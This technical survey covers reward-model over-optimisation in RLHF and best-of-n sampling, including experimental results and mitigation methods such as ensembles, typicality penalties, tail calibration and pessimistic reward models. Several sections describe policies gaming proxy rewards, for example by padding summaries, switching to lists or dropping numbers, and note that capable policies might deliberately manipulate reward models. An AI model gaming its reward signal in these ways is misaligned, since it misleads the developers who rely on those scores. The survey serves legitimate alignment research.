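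A more recent experiment suggests the opposite. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained policies of four sizes to write short stories. The proxies were language models that wrote out a comparison of two stories and then named the better one. Gold ratings peaked earlier for larger policies, at around step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy, around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy, and about step 460, near the end of the run, for the two smaller ones. With a second kind of proxy, which named the better story without reasoning, larger policies simply got higher gold ratings.

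The two results do not directly conflict, because Gao and colleagues located the peak by KL divergence and Raychev and colleagues by training step, and KL divergence may change by a different amount per step in a larger policy. Raychev and colleagues also used a different training method, online DPO, which samples two answers at a time from the current policy and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other.

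### Fresh labels in repeated rounds

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate how much it helps to retrain the reward model on new comparisons as the policy changes. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k rounds of d/k each, with fresh labels before every round. They assume that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k rounds gain

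d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra gain over a single round is β × d × log k. In the illustration, covering the distance to the single-round peak in four rounds would give a gold reward of about 3.2 instead of 1.34.

The formula can't hold for large k, as the researchers say. Each round starts at d = 0, where the fitted curve has an impossible infinite slope, so the formula predicts unlimited gain as the rounds get shorter. If log(1 + d) replaced log d, the total would never exceed α × d, or about 4.2 here.

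Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF with PPO training. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 million and 160 million, and the judge had 7 billion. Each of the four rounds added new labels from the judge, covering the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. Most settings were run with eight random seeds.

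In the first round, the gold score collapsed and turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence in every setting that reset the policy to the reference policy each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

The best method trained the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy each round. Continuing from the previous round's policy did much worse. Once a policy trained this way had over-optimised, further rounds did not correct it, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

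These results undermine both assumptions behind the formula. The distances add up only if each round continues from the last policy, the recipe that failed. Under the best recipe, the coefficients are unlikely to have stayed constant, because the proxies tracked the judge more closely with each round. Fresh labels help, but Wolf and colleagues did not fit the formula to their curves, so its β × d × log k term remains untested.

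### Later experiments on the shape of the curve

Other researchers have also found that the gold reward rises and then falls under PPO. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reported this pattern with a proxy and a policy of 1.3 billion parameters each and a judge of 6.7 billion. The first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiment replicated it more recently with more seeds.

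GRPO-type training shows the same pattern in image generators. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) reports experiments with two such methods in which proxy scores rose quickly while gold scores fell sharply, and the images became unusable. One of the rewards checked whether the image contained the requested words, so it was closer to a verifier than to a learned reward model. About midway through training on that reward, the words were right, but the images no longer matched the rest of the prompt and had begun to look alike.

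Raychev and colleagues found an especially clear disagreement between the proxy and the judge in one online DPO run, where the policy and the proxy each had 4 billion parameters. They rated successive versions of the policy on the Elo scale used in chess, first using the proxy's choices and then using those of the 32-billion-parameter judge (the gold rating). Between steps 320 and 460, the proxy rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. These changes imply that the proxy would prefer the later version's stories to the earlier version's about 72% of the time, and the judge would do so about 15% of the time. This was a single run, and its ratings were noisy, with the gold rating falling from 577 to 501 in the last ten steps alone.

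The gold reward does not always fall, however. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter model, each with a different share of the training labels reversed, and used each in turn as the judge for the other nine. Under best-of-n, the gold reward hardly fell when the judge was trained on unaltered labels, but it fell clearly for nearly every proxy when 15% of the judge's training labels were reversed. How the gold reward changes therefore depends on the judge as well as on the proxy and the optimisation method.

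*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a review of reward hacking, lists other shapes the true reward curve can take when an imperfect proxy selects among samples. True reward can rise throughout, for example when the proxy's only error is a constant added to every score. It can also fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, applied the best-of-n formula to 14 publicly available reward models on mathematics problems. Because the answers were either right or wrong, they could use correctness in place of a judge. They fitted one curve to the proxy reward and one to the true reward, and measured over-optimisation as the area between the curves divided by the area under the true one. However, they sampled only 1,024 answers per problem, a KL divergence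 of about 6 nats, which is within the range of the original data. They also assumed the formula without testing it against alternatives.

### How the amount of preference data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they argue, the achievable gain in gold reward scales as

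√min(log M, K)

A simplified model accounts for the early rise in gold reward with √KL in the earlier experiments. It treats the gold rewards of all possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Choosing the best of n answers then gains at most σ√(2 log n) and moves the policy by about log n nats, so moving the policy by K nats gains at most σ√(2K).

The number of comparisons sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and only a share p of them are suitable for a given prompt. The developer knows nothing about the other suitable answers, so even a perfect choice among the known ones gains at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The smaller of the two limits applies. Aouad and colleagues prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of this limit.

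Suppose that p is 1% and M is 300,000. Then log(1 + 2pM) is 8.7, and the gain can't exceed 4.2 standard deviations however far the policy moves. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit to 4.7 standard deviations. A developer gains nothing from a KL budget much above 8.7 nats in the first case or 11 nats in the second. Nobody knows p, so developers can use the theory to work out how the budget should grow with the data, but not how large it should be.

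This model explains why the gain levels off, but it doesn't explain the fall. The proxy in the proof gives each answer its average gold reward given all the comparisons, so choosing an answer with a higher proxy reward never lowers the expected gold reward. The model leaves out the worse errors that real reward models make on unfamiliar answers.

The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter judge and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained proxies of each size on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers from a fixed 4-billion-parameter model. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. They did the same for exponential tilting by reweighting the sampled answers. In some runs they added noise to the judge's labels, which changed 33.6% of them.

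The table shows how much of the variation in peak gold reward each formula explained (R²), where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6B | Exact | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 |
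| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

The experiment clearly supports slow, logarithmic growth, because √M fitted much worse. The evidence for √log M over log M is weaker. With the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as √log M, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. √log M had a statistically significant advantage only for the two larger proxies with exact labels. The two formulas are hard to separate because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a graph of √log M against log M departs from a straight line by at most about 4% of its total rise.

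Aouad and colleagues estimated what ideal KL-penalised reinforcement learning would produce by reweighting 8,192 samples, without training a policy. The resulting tilted distribution can't move more than log 8,192, or about 9 nats, from the samples, whereas PPO in Wolf and colleagues' experiment went beyond 200 nats. The law may therefore describe best-of-n well and still be wrong for policy-gradient training, a case Aouad and colleagues leave for future work.

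They also chose the best n using the gold reward on the test prompts. A developer can't do that, so the gains at a given M are an upper bound on what selection would achieve in practice.

### Errors that a simulated judge misses

A falling gold reward shows that the scores of two reward models, the proxy and the judge, have diverged. The experiment assumes that the judge's scores are correct. Researchers usually make the judge much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this difference in size represents human preferences being too complex for any finite network to capture.

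But the simulated judge, or gold reward model, often has a lot in common with the proxy. Gao and colleagues built both from GPT-3 models and trained the proxies on the judge's own labels. They warn that errors are substantially correlated between reward models. If judge and proxy both overrate long answers, optimisation will produce longer answers and raise both scores, so the gold reward will not reveal a problem that a user would notice. Over-optimisation could then begin earlier in real use than the curves suggest.

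Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out another source of error, the annotators' own mistakes. Even a perfect model of the annotators' choices would reproduce these mistakes, such as a preference for answers that only appear to do what was asked. They add that the policies they tested were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the laws may not hold for policies that are.

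Raychev and colleagues had a second, larger judge check some of their results. The first judge had rated policies trained with one kind of proxy higher at their peaks than policies trained with the other, by 135 Elo points in one setting and 269 in another, which correspond to winning roughly 69% and 82% of comparisons. The second judge did not confirm this advantage. Comparing 40 pairs of stories in each setting, it chose the supposedly better policies 17 times and 25 times, or 52.5% overall. The sample is small, however, and both judges belong to the Qwen3 family of models.

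In a sample of stories from a policy at its gold peak, 94% began with the same line. The judge saw one pair of stories at a time, so the repetition did not lower the policy's rating.

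## Experiments on reducing over-optimisation

Most of the experiments with a simulated judge optimised the score of a single reward model. Researchers have since tried scoring answers more cautiously, selecting less strictly, and keeping the trained policy away from answers that the reward model cannot score reliably. Some of these remedies apply to both selection and policy gradients, but don't work equally well for both.

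### How an ensemble scores an answer

An ensemble is a group of reward models that a developer trains on the same comparisons with different random seeds. If only one member overrates an answer, the others can outweigh it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Thomas Coste and three colleagues, compares three scoring rules. Mean scoring averages the members' scores, worst-case scoring takes the lowest, and uncertainty-weighted scoring subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

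score = mean of the members' scores − λ × variance of the members' scores

Suppose five reward models score two of the wine-stain answers, and one of the five greatly overrates apologies.

| | Five scores | Mean | Worst-case | Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (workable steps) | 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| D (apology) | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 3.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

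Mean scoring selects the apology, and the two conservative rules select A. If all five models scored apologies too high in the same way, their scores would agree and none of the rules would help.

Worst-case scoring also needs scores on a common scale. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, so a model may give the lowest score only because its constant is the lowest. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed the constants by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

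### Ensembles under best-of-n and PPO

Coste and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter judge, and ensembles of five reward models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters each. In half of the experiments they reversed 25% of the judge's labels, because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

For best-of-n, they drew up to 12,500 answers per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With the 44-million-parameter models, all three rules raised the final gold reward over the average single reward model by about 30% with exact labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring showed no over-optimisation, but mean scoring still over-optimised with noisy labels. The noisy case is more informative because the researchers had found over-optimisation hard to produce in this range with exact labels.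 The change in the answers was less impressive than the percentages. With noisy labels, the judge preferred the ensemble's choice to a single model's for about 58% of prompts.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced it but did not remove it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 removed it without noticeably reducing gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to remove it, and that penalty reduced gold reward substantially.

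The next table gives the judge's win rates for ensembles against single reward models, all trained on noisy labels.

| Reward model size | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, uncertainty-weighted | PPO, mean | PPO, uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Under best-of-n, averaging the reward models' scores gives most of the benefit. Under PPO with the smallest reward models, averaging is no better than using a single model, and the whole gain comes from penalising disagreement. One likely reason is that PPO can keep raising the score of whichever member is easiest to exploit. With noisy labels, the variance between the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimised the mean, but only by about 20% when it optimised the uncertainty-weighted score.

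Four or five reward models seem to be enough. Going from three to four brought a noticeable gain, but a fifth added little. A developer cannot easily pick one good model instead, because validation loss did not predict which would be over-optimised. In one set of five, the model with the highest loss resisted over-optimisation, while others with lower losses did not.

### Errors that every member shares

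Eisenstein and colleagues used real human comparisons and reached a less favourable conclusion. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five separately pretrained networks five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared a pretrained network, as Coste and colleagues' did.

Differences in pretraining matter more than differences in fine-tuning. When two 220-million-parameter models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they agreed 70% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 45% if they did not. At 3 billion parameters, the figures were 57% and 40%, so larger models did not agree more. On dialogue, models from different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time at every size. Ensemble members that share a pretraining run therefore make many of the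 same mistakes and provide less protection against over-optimisation.

In best-of-64 sampling on the summarisation task, summaries chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the reference policy's 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run and to 90.0% with an ensemble from five. The rule for combining the ensemble's scores made little difference, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

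PPO again led to more over-optimisation. The table gives the larger model's average score for summarisation policies trained with PPO against the smallest reward models. All the ensembles averaged their members' scores.

| KL penalty | Single reward model | Ensemble, one pretraining run | Ensemble, five pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
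| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

With the ensemble from five pretraining runs, the penalty could be weaker before the policies got worse, but they still got worse in the last row. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, scores on this task were still rising at the weakest penalty, so larger reward models helped more here than ensembling.

The researchers then looked for changes in the trained policies' outputs that every member of the ensemble rewarded. On dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half, although only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected training answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. On a third task, where the reward was a classifier for factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors. Ensembles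 did not prevent any of these changes.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well for borderline answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The judge can share these errors, and more of the PPO policies turned out to be over-optimised when the judge was a language model that had not seen the preference data.

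An ensemble can detect an error only when its reward models disagree. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 instead measure how unusual an answer is, which can expose an error even when every reward model makes it.

### Preferring typical answers in best-of-n

Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, add a bonus for resembling the other samples. Their rule returns the answer with the highest value of

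r(y) + w × (average similarity of y to the n samples)

where the similarity compares the meanings of two texts by the angle between their embeddings, numerical representations from another network. At w = 0 this is ordinary best-of-n, and at a very large w it returns the most typical sample, whatever its score. They also tried a KL penalty in place of the bonus, and it rarely improved on best-of-n. They argue that KL divergence is a poor guide for a small batch because it treats "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." as entirely different outputs.

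They tested the rule with two language models, three proxy reward models and up to 128 samples, on general instructions and on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Eurus, a stronger reward model, provided the gold scores. On general instructions, the proxies' rankings of answers correlated with Eurus's at only 0.32 to 0.40. The rule beat ordinary best-of-n in most settings. The best w varied from 0.05 to 20, so developers must tune it for each reward model and task, but about 10 prompts with gold scores were enough to find a good value. Models trained with DPO on the rule's choices also got higher gold rewards than models trained on best-of-n's choices.

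In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider comparing every pair of samples impractical even for moderate n, because the time it takes grows with n². This objection is weaker for the similarity measure in these tests, because a developer can compute the batch's average normalised embedding once and use it to find each answer's average cosine similarity to the batch.

Yu and colleagues measure unusualness with the reward model's own internal features. They train a small network to predict these features on typical answers from the policy. It predicts them badly on unfamiliar answers, so their method, which they call caution, subtracts the squared prediction error from the reward:

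r(y) − λ × (prediction error)²

They drew up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and selected among them with OASST, the weakest reward model in the chi-squared experiments. They measured true quality by whether the final answer was correct. They trained the small network only on questions from the GSM8K training set, so the harder mathematics of MATH-500 and the varied reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard were unlike its training data.

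| Accuracy | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, at its best n | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Reward model, n = 512 | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution, n = 512 | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Caution alone, n = 512 | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution at n = 512 outperformed the unmodified reward model at its best n, a result the chi-squared penalty rarely achieved. Accuracy with caution still fell slightly from its peak of 82.6%. On the other two tasks, choosing the most typical answer without the reward model worked better than combining typicality with reward, so caution was compensating for a reward model that made results worse.

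Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the requested format, and caution moved it to 996th place. In another, caution moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Typical answers follow the format, so a simple format check could catch part of what the small network detects.

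The choice of features also affects accuracy. When the small network predicted the outputs of a random network instead of the reward model's features, accuracy at n = 512 was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution at the same weight. More complex predictors fitted the features better but made selection slightly worse, apparently because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well.

### Choosing how strictly to select

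Other methods leave the reward alone and adjust the selection. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose HedgeTune, which chooses n from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. It replaces each proxy score with its quantile u, so that best-of-n's average true reward is

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du, over u from 0 to 1

where Q(u) is the average true reward of answers at quantile u. HedgeTune looks for the n at which the slope of V is zero. It can also tune soft best-of-n, by finding the β at which true reward and proxy quantile are uncorrelated among the returned answers.

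Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. An answer at quantile u becomes (μu + 1) × exp(μ(u − 1)) times as likely. The resulting distribution is within 0.007 nats of exponential tilting on the quantile, which gives the highest possible win rate at a given KL divergence. Ordinary best-of-n was already close to that optimum, so the main practical advantage is that μ can take any positive value, while n must be a whole number.

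The first experiment tested these methods on a single prompt with 60,000 answers, using an artificial true reward that matched the proxy except among the highest-scoring answers, where it fell as the proxy rose. When the two disagreed on the top 5% of answers, tuned soft best-of-n got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 samples onwards. The second experiment trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts from the data of Coste and colleagues. When the gold reward rose and then fell with further optimisation, each of the three methods could be tuned to a setting at or near the peak. When optimising the proxy lowered the gold reward from the start, the best setting was to sample directly from the reference policy.

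HedgeTune relies on a theorem that is false in general, that V has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. If Q(u) = 10u − 2u²⁰ + u¹⁰⁰⁰, for example, V falls from 8.54 at n = 19 to 8.30 at n = 175, then rises to 8.84 at n = 5,000. A search for a zero slope could therefore stop at a peak even though V is higher elsewhere. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a more careful version, that V has no more turning points than Q.

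Their method, tail calibration, examines only the top of Q, where best-of-n gets its choices. At n = 64, about half of the returned answers come from the top 1% of scores. The tail excess is the average true reward of the top-scoring answers minus the average over all answers. It is negative when the top-scoring answers are worse on average than random ones, which can happen even when overall accuracy is high. In simulations where the scores of bad answers had the largest errors, best-of-n did worse than random selection, although in one of these cases the reward model still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

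Gui, Shao and colleagues applied the idea to 13 learned reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt and correctness as the true reward. They calculated the tail excess for the top four answers on half of the prompts. If it was negative, they capped n at the value that performed best on that half and tested the cap on the other half.

Tail excess was negative in 6 of the 65 combinations, all on a benchmark of Python programs. On that benchmark, the reward model Eurus did best at n = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. Three others did best at n = 1, so any selection made results worse, and by n = 32 they had lost between 7.6 and 17.1 points. One of these three, Nemotron, has 340 billion parameters, so even a very large reward model can fail this way.

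| Gain in accuracy over best-of-32 | All 65 combinations | The 6 with negative tail excess |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on n | 0.85 points | 9.24 points |
| Soft best-of-n, based on ranks | 0.68 points | 9.16 points |

The cap did no better than soft best-of-n, and ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a cap would help almost as well as tail excess did. Tail excess does show which values of n are risky, but only up to the 32 answers sampled, so a rare exploit outside that sample would go undetected.

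Both methods need some answers with known true quality. Best-of-Tails, which Hsu, Lei and Chen proposed in March 2026, can work without them. As Gui, Shao and colleagues describe it, the method uses the Hill estimator, a standard measure, to estimate how heavy the tail of the proxy scores is. It then uses the result to set a penalty that places selection between optimistic and pessimistic. The penalty comes from the Tsallis family of divergences, which includes KL and chi-squared. Gui, Shao and colleagues could not compare the method with their cap, because the public data lacked the policy's probabilities for its answers. In their own tests, a simpler measure, the spread of the top scores, predicted the failures worse than chance. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the top answers are good, so a method without labels has to rely on an assumed link between the shape of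 the scores and their errors.

### Restricting what the trained policy writes

A policy trained with a policy-gradient method can learn to write unfamiliar answers more and more often, so a remedy has to influence what the policy learns. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict the next token in the answers used to train the reward model. A token counts as unsupported if this model assigns it zero probability, and an answer counts as unsupported if it contains any such token.

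The distinction between supported and unsupported answers identifies many of the cases where the proxy reward model is less reliable. In comparisons between answers from RLHF training and answers from the initial model, the proxy agreed with the judge 75.9% of the time on supported answers and 58.1% on unsupported ones. The share of unsupported answers grew during training.

Their method changes PPO's value function by giving unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and calculating the values of other tokens as usual. The policy learns to avoid unsupported tokens, and the values of its remaining choices are then exactly what ordinary training would give. A KL penalty, by contrast, restricts good changes as well as bad ones. Dai and colleagues prove that each update improves a supported policy until it reaches the best one, and they report that the method prevented over-optimisation better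 than its competitors. A single network predicts both the reward and the next token, with about the same reward accuracy as a standard reward model.

The proof assumes probabilities of exactly zero, but a language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so a developer has to choose a cutoff. GRPO would also need a different version because it has no value function.

### A reward model trained against selection

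Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, change the reward model before any policy training begins. They start with an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to minimise

(average score of its own best-of-n answers − average score of a reference policy's answers) + β × (loss on the human comparisons)

Each round selects the samples that the current reward model scores highest, and training then lowers their scores. The loss on human comparisons limits how far the scores fall, because a reward model that gave low scores to good answers would stop predicting what people chose. Using best-of-n as the opponent avoids training a second network at the same time, which often makes adversarial training unstable.

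The pessimistic reward model works with both best-of-n and PPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time with the pessimistic reward model, compared with 32.0% with the original. PPO without a KL penalty also performed well with the pessimistic reward model, even though its policy moved far from the starting model. It matched or beat DPO and two other preference-training methods on the summaries. On movie reviews, where the researchers knew the true reward, it did significantly better than the baselines.

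These results suggest that a large KL divergence is harmless if the reward model stays accurate enough throughout optimisation. However, the theoretical guarantee covers only best-of-n, and the fine-tuning lowers scores only for exploits that appear among its n samples. PPO can reach answers that the reference policy almost never produces, so it could still find exploits that the reward model was never trained on.

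### Stopping training early

Early stopping needs no new reward model, but it does need a way to tell when quality has peaked. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected the gold reward in much the same way as early stopping. Eisenstein and colleagues preferred the penalty because a policy partway through a run may not be the best available at its KL divergence, and a longer run with a stronger penalty might find a better one. They therefore trained a separate policy at each penalty strength for a fixed number of steps, usually 20,000.

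Early stopping may matter less when the reward signal is good enough. Coste and colleagues extended PPO from 3,000 to 10,000 steps with noisy labels and a KL penalty of 0.01, and the gold reward under the ensembles stayed close to its best. They concluded that ensembles remove the need for early stopping. That holds for their judge and reward models, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that errors shared by ensemble members built up during training, and an ensemble does not reveal these errors.

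A developer could use rising disagreement within an ensemble to decide when to stop, without new human labels. This would not detect the lists and the lengthening summaries, but counting list items or words would. Such counts only work for changes that somebody has thought to measure.

### The cost of a wrong setting

With best-of-n, a developer who has chosen too large an n can lower it for the next request, which also reduces the compute needed. Scoring 32 answers per prompt is enough to compare every n from 1 to 32, because the same answers can be reused to evaluate the smaller values. But very large values take a lot of compute to check. Coste and colleagues used about 700 hours of GPU time to generate and score 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts.

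Jinnai and colleagues point out that when preferences change, best-of-n needs only an updated reward model, while a trained policy needs retraining.

Policy-gradient training stores any learned faults in the policy's weights. If the developer saved checkpoints and the fault appeared late, they can quickly go back to an earlier one, but they have to measure true quality at each checkpoint to find the right one, because the proxy reward will usually be highest at the last. If the fault appeared early, the developer has to correct the reward or the penalty and train again. Continuing from the faulty policy with a better reward model may not work. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, further rounds did not fix policies that had already over-optimised.

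Filtered fine-tuning falls between the two. It also changes the weights, so lowering n afterwards doesn't affect the trained model. But a developer who kept the sampled answers can rescore them with a better reward model and restart supervised training from the earlier model, without generating new answers.

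## Whether a reward model that selects well also trains well

A developer can compare reward models with relatively little compute by using best-of-n. The policy writes one set of answers, each reward model selects the ones it scores highest, and the developer checks the selections. Comparing reward models by reinforcement learning takes a separate training run for each. Best-of-n would save a lot of work if its results predicted those of reinforcement learning, but the two methods depend on different properties of the scores.

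Best-of-n only needs a correct ranking of samples from a fixed policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, because it selects the truly best of the n samples. Policy gradients also depend on the size of the gaps between scores and on the scores of outputs that the policy starts to produce only later in training. Eisenstein and colleagues found that equally accurate reward models increasingly disagreed on those later outputs.

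### Reward variance

The reward variance for a prompt is the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's answers. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random answers, so it is low when the reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to generate.

Suppose again that the policy writes each of the four wine-stain answers 25% of the time, and that the original scores are the true rewards. With exact gradients, no KL penalty and one adjustable parameter per answer, the average true reward rises at a rate of

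Σ π(y)² × (true reward of y − average true reward) × (r(y) − average r)

The table compares three reward models and sets the rate for the flat one to 1.

| Reward model | Scores for A, C, B, D | Pairs in the right order | True reward, best-of-4 | Initial rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6 of 6 | 0.624 | 100 |
| Accurate but flat | 0.007, 0.005, 0.003, 0.002 | 6 of 6 | 0.624 | 1 |
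| Inaccurate | 0.7, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 3 of 6 | 0.549 | 39 |

Best-of-4 works equally well with the two accurate reward models and worse with the inaccurate one. Policy-gradient training starts 39 times faster with the inaccurate reward model than with the flat accurate one. All three rank A first, so training would eventually settle on A in every case.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

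(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

A millionfold drop in variance therefore makes this minimum time a hundred times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the proxy reward. The gradient is tiny when the variance is low, and most of the proof shows that it cannot increase quickly. For policies with one parameter per answer, the paper also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that misorders almost every pair of answers can be fast if it scores a good answer far above the rest.

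Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If a reward model gives response A a score of 1 and every other response −1, the variance is 1 for a policy that writes A half the time and 0.004 for a policy that writes A once in 1,000 tries.

### Training with accurate but flat scores

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They used ArmoRM, the strong reward model from the chi-squared experiments, as the judge. They trained five proxies on ArmoRM's labels, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy and taking the rest from UltraFeedback, a public set of other models' answers. To make a perfectly accurate but flat reward model, they multiplied ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. They put all the reward models on a common overall scale before measuring the variance.

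| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, flattened | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The experiments used RLOO, a policy-gradient method whose baseline is the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. Training on the flattened reward model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy could raise the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself.

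After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of them deliberately extreme. In four variants of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the correlation for variance was only 0.26 to 0.41.

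Despite the fast start, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies in longer runs and could fall. Policies trained on the more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence.

The KL penalty may explain some of the flattened model's poor results. Dividing the scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts made a β of 0.05 equivalent to 50, so even a finished run would stay close to the reference policy on those prompts.

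A second experiment used four public reward models, and the best one depended on the policy. The reward model from the Tulu project raised the gold reward most for a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves, by 0.320 compared with 0.274 to 0.280 for the others. The Tulu reward model raised the gold reward least for Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model, by 0.097 compared with 0.101 to 0.124. Another reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest reward variance with every policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward. It was also the least accurate and never produced the largest gain in gold reward.

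### Whether rescaling helps

In the wine-stain example, a developer could multiply the flat scores by 100 and recover the faster run. GRPO rescales scores automatically when it divides by the standard deviation, so it would give A an advantage of +1.43 under both accurate reward models. GRPO should therefore work much better than RLOO with the flattened ArmoRM, whose scores are exact scaled-down copies of the originals, but Razin and colleagues did not report that test.

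GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards also magnifies a learned reward model's noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. True quality then accounts for 80% of the variance in scores on a prompt where its standard deviation is 0.1, but only 4% where its standard deviation is 0.01, and GRPO gives both prompts the same weight.

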